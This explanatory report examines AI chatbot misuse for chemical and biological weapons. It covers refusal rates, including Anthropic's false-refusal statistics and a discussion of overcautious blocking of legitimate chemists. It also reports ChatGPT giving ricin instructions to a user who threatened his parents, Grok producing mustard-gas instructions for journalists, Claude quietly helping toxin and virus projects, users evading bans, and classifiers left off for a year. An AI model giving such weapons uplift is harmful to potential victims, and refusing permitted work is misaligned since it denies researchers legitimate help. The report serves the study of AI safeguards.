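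In one of the conversations, early in 2026, a user asked ChatGPT how to make ricin and got a detailed reply. Ricin is a plant toxin, so the Biological Weapons Convention covers it, but the Chemical Weapons Convention also lists it by name in Schedule 1. Tallies of biological and chemical cases could therefore both include this conversation, and adding them together would count it twice.

Accounts of the conversation differ on when the user stated a motive. 김 (2026) reports in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo (*“부모 살해할 거야” 독극물 제조법 묻자 술술… AI의 섬뜩한 친절*) that the user said the instructions were for killing his parents when he asked for them. *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*, from the Romanian outlet Realitatea, places the remark after the answer. OpenAI's safeguards failed in either case, because the request was for a scheduled chemical. If the threat came first, they failed on about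 the easiest case possible. If it came afterward, the more serious question is what OpenAI did once it had read the threat.

Most of the other questions were about poisons, and the distinction between a poison and a chemical weapon is partly legal. Under the general purpose criterion, a toxic chemical intended for murder has no permitted purpose. But in *Bond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court declined to apply the federal law that implements the Convention to a woman who had tried to injure her husband's lover with chemicals. Poisoning one person also requires far less than the mass-casualty attacks in developers' thresholds. The figure of hundreds therefore doesn't show how many users wanted a chemical weapon in CB-1's sense.

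OpenAI replied that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, evaluates them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information. A spokesperson told the Journal that the company's protections had become "significantly stronger". According to the Journal's sources, as cited in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI had flagged GPT-5 internally as high-risk in the summer of 2025 but lowered the rating that fall, even though employees kept finding problematic answers after its release.

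Other developers' models may have the same weakness, though the accounts differ on this too. Herald Business says the Journal found most chatbots, including Claude and Gemini, similarly vulnerable. Realitatea says only that users had put similar questions to Claude, Gemini and Grok, and doesn't report how those models answered.

### When a developer tells the police

OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report the users to the authorities, and no US federal law required it to. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a single user's request for a poison recipe would probably not count as one. OpenAI told the Journal that it refers such requests to law enforcement when it considers them a credible real-world danger.

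This policy leaves a hard judgment to a private company. Christian's *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter’s Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident* describes what happened before a February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's automated review had flagged the future attacker's conversations, and employees urged the company's leaders to alert the police, but the leaders decided against it. The case did not involve chemicals, but it shows that a developer can detect a warning and still misjudge it.

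If companies had to report every flagged user, they would report many innocent people, since most flags are false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Still, a police unit could review hundreds of users, so the volume doesn't explain why OpenAI reported none of them. Privacy is a better reason, as is the likelihood that many of the users were just curious. Neither is a persuasive reason not to report someone who asked for ricin and spoke of killing his parents.

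Outsiders can't check how OpenAI applies its policy. In a report on July to December 2025, OpenAI says it received 309 government requests for user data and disclosed data in response to 209. Ten of the 309 were emergency requests, and one of those led to a disclosure. The figures cover only government requests, so they don't show how many users OpenAI reported on its own initiative.

### No confirmed chemical attack

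None of these accounts contains a court ruling or official finding that a chatbot helped someone plan or carry out a chemical attack. In the nearest case, Inc. reports that Indian authorities arrested a doctor in 2025 over a plot to attack crowded areas of major cities with a plant toxin, evidently ricin. It cites the Indian Express for the claim that officials recovered evidence from his ChatGPT history.

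An arrest does not establish guilt, and a chat history can prove what a suspect was planning without showing that the answers helped him. A doctor could also read the medical literature on toxins without a chatbot. Confirming a case of uplift would require a record of what the suspect asked, what he received, and what he could do afterward that he couldn't do before.

Inc. also describes a January 2026 investigation in which the British radio station LBC got Grok to provide instructions for the same toxin and for two purely chemical agents, chlorine gas and mustard gas. The people asking were journalists, so this was a test of safeguards and not a case of misuse, and Inc. doesn't say whether a chemist checked the answers. Anthropic also found in tests that Claude had knowingly given small amounts of help toward chemical weapons, as Axios reported in February.

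Registers of AI incidents can blur these distinctions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that sorts news stories into incidents, which have caused harm, and hazards, which might. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026) classes the Journal's story as an incident, although it identifies nobody who was hurt. Counting such entries would therefore measure news coverage rather than harm from chatbots. The entry also treats the chatbots' answers in general as verified, whereas the Journal's sources said reviewers had found some of them accurate. According to a label on the page, AI generated the summary and the reasoning.

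### Anthropic's misuse report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 10, 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers seven kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, fraud, biological misuse and conventional weapons, but not chemical weapons. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, so the omission doesn't prove that nobody tried to use Claude for a chemical weapon.

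Three of the five biological cases concern viruses. In the first, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work on altering a mosquito-borne virus. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. In the second, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages about bird flu with Claude over several weeks, although classifiers confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models. In the third, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on another family of viruses in about an hour.

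The other two cases are the closest the report comes to chemical evidence, although Anthropic classifies them under biology. One researcher with state support built a catalog of venom molecules and software to optimize them for both paralysis and pain relief. Another redesigned toxins on a computer for a national program and asked Claude to keep the agents' identities vague in progress reports. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* notes that these substances are not transmissible. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers toxic chemicals of any origin, so a toxin made for use as a weapon would be both a chemical and a biological weapon.

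Neither case shows that anyone was building a weapon. Anthropic calls the people involved working scientists and writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It withholds their names, institutions and countries for that reason. Anthropic's own publications show how hard it is to judge such work. In August, its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cited the blood-pressure drug captopril as a benefit that can come from studying toxic components of snake venom. A month later, the company reported banning a researcher whose venom project had painkillers among its goals. The bans may well have been justified, since the researchers had evaded regional restrictions and tried to disguise their work, but that behavior is grounds for suspicion rather than proof of a weapons program.

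Anthropic argues that openly malicious users are usually unsophisticated, because a careful user would present dangerous work as ordinary research. Some scientists may not know what their work is for. The company compares them to the thousands of people in the Soviet biological weapons program, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Questioning such a scientist would not reveal the work's purpose, even if they answered honestly.

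Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before its release. Weber called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, was less certain. He told Volz that the company didn't know whether the virus research was meant for a weapon, although such work at a military institute was concerning. In WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, the computer scientist John Thickstun objects that companies are making such value judgments for society without democratic oversight.

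The report's clearest evidence of people building a weapon with a model's help concerns rockets. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software and then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. Helping someone diagnose a failed test is a form of tutoring, which is what critics of the "already online" objection worry about. But the group already had engineering experience and the hardware, and software is easier to convey in text than laboratory skill. The case shows that some weapon-makers use models this way but leaves open whether it would work for a chemist.

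Banning accounts had limited effect in some of these cases. The Yemeni group had already built simulation tools that don't depend on Claude. The operator of the research platform regained access within days of the first bans, and the platform used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. A refusal by one developer may therefore do little more than delay a determined user, unless other developers refuse too.

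### A year of conversations without filters

Developers can miss harmful requests even on their own systems. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with its models to help train them. The Next Web, drawing on the company's August risk report, says that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious content, so nobody reviewed that content at the time. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the kind of person CB-1 describes.

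Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a few possibly dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse.

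The result is reassuring about the 62 transcripts, but less so about the red-teaming group, which staff only sampled. If 34 of that group's 378 transcripts had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in 20. Anthropic also concedes that a vendor could probably have hired someone with bad intentions as a red-teamer. That person's requests would have looked like everyone else's in the group.

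No public source establishes whether the chemical filters were also off. The Next Web's account mentions only the biological classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues trained a single system on rules for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and if a system like that was switched off, the chemical protection would have been lost too. The later review can't settle the question because Sonnet 5 was used to look for biological content.

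Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Short conversations are less reassuring for chemistry, where a trained person might need only a few answers. Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that other unknown problems of this kind exist. In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including, for about two weeks, Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers.

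The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives Anthropic credit for disclosing failures it could have kept quiet, provided it hasn't left out the worst ones. He doubts that it would reliably notice serious problems, because it missed, until a later review, more than 141,000 instances in which a model under evaluation had unintended internet access. That failure concerned the behavior of models, not users, but both kinds of problem go unnoticed if nobody reviews the records.

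### What the cases leave out

The number of published cases depends on how much misuse there is, how much of it developers detect, and how much of that they disclose:

published cases = actual cases × share detected × share disclosed.

Five published cases could mean about 13 actual ones if developers detect 80 percent and disclose half of those, or 200 if they detect 25 percent and disclose a tenth. These rates are hypothetical, and no developer has published real ones. A rise in published cases from one year to the next may also reflect better detection.

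Detected cases of misuse also overrepresent careless users, who are easier to catch. Suppose that 20 careless malicious users state their purpose openly and 20 careful ones hide it, and that a developer catches 80 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second. The developer will find 16 careless users and one careful one, and could easily conclude that 94 percent of malicious users are careless, when the true share is half.

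Some of the people developers catch were never dangerous. LBC's journalists, for example, would have appeared in xAI's records as people asking how to make mustard gas. The Journal said it was unclear whether the users it described wanted a weapon or were testing the chatbot's limits. An investigation could sometimes tell the difference, but OpenAI reported none of its users, so the police had no reports to investigate.

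Attacks that never happened are even harder to count. A person who gets a refusal may give up, turn to a book, or download an open model, and the developer normally sees none of this. A successful attack by someone who consulted a chatbot doesn't prove uplift either. Pearl describes a New York Times report that members of the militant group Boko Haram asked a chatbot about modifying motorcycles and later used the motorcycles in an attack. He points out that a good book would probably have helped them as much.

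### False refusals on chemical topics

Safeguards also affect people with legitimate questions. In its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports how often its models refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The tests covered six languages, and each request was a single message.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Refused with extended thinking | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
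|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 0.13% | 0.08% | 0.86% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05% | 0.04% | 1.13% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.10% | 0.08% | 0.69% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.23% | 0.27% | 0.22% |

Opus 4.5 was the safest of the four models on harmful requests but also the most likely to refuse harmless ones. Extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, had reduced false refusals in the other three models but increased them in Opus 4.5. Anthropic says the increase was mainly on legitimate questions about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, where more reasoning sometimes made the model more cautious.

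The card gives no separate rate for chemical topics, which could be much higher than the average. If one prompt in 20 had concerned chemical weapons and those prompts had produced a third of the refusals (both figures are invented), the rate on them would have been

0.27% × (1/3) ÷ (1/20) = 1.8%.

Most users would never notice such a rate, but a historian of chemical warfare or a treaty lawyer who asked 100 questions could expect about two refusals. Opus 4.5 also refused harmless requests more often in Arabic (0.32 percent) than in English (0.17 percent).

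Newer figures mostly concern biology and measure something slightly different. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it deliberately set the classifiers to block almost all biology questions. Blocked questions go to the less capable Opus 5, so users still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one. In August the company retrained the classifier on more detailed rules and reported about 85 percent fewer of these fallbacks in its testing. It expected the biggest improvement for everyday health questions, education and clinical work.

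Anthropic still sends questions on toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and says that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional drug development. Both subjects overlap heavily with chemistry, so some chemists are probably still among the users who lose most. Anthropic gives no false-refusal rate for chemists, and the 85 percent drop doesn't show how many legitimate questions are still blocked. The fallback also limits the harm from a mistake only to the extent that Opus 5 is less dangerous than Fable 5, and Opus 5 wrote the virus researchers' grant application in an hour.

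OpenAI has faced the same tradeoff. The Decoder, citing the Journal, reports that executives told staff the models shouldn't refuse too often, because that would block health researchers. The report is evidence of what the executives feared, but it names no researcher whose work suffered. A better source is OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, in which the company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. It gives no figures for how many researchers are affected or how much time they lose. Without such figures, nobody can reliably estimate the benefit lost when a developer withholds an answer.

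### Vetted access

Developers try to reduce these drawbacks by giving selected users a less restricted service. OpenAI offers its program to institutions that already have service agreements with it, after considering their governance, biosafety and security controls. In 2025 Anthropic checked that an organization was legitimate before exempting its users from the classifiers.

Anthropic has since built this division into its products. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but only members of trusted access programs can use Mythos 5.1. Through its Life Sciences Verification Program, Anthropic also gives professionals in the life sciences versions of Mythos, Opus and Sonnet that are more permissive about biology.

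These programs are designed for the life sciences and, for Mythos 5.1, cybersecurity. A pharmacologist or toxicologist might qualify, but the published terms don't mention pesticide chemists, treaty inspectors or people who dispose of old chemical munitions. OpenAI also requires a service agreement, which favors large institutions over independent researchers and small public-health agencies.

Weber wants to go further and restrict models capable of this level of biological research to trusted researchers. That would keep out anonymous users, but it would also make stolen or disguised accounts more valuable. It would help less in Anthropic's own cases, where the users were working scientists and at least one had a credible institution behind him. A developer can verify that a laboratory is real, but the same laboratory may do both medical and military work. To catch misuse there, the developer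 would also have to review approved users' requests, and would have the same difficulty telling a painkiller project from a weapons project.
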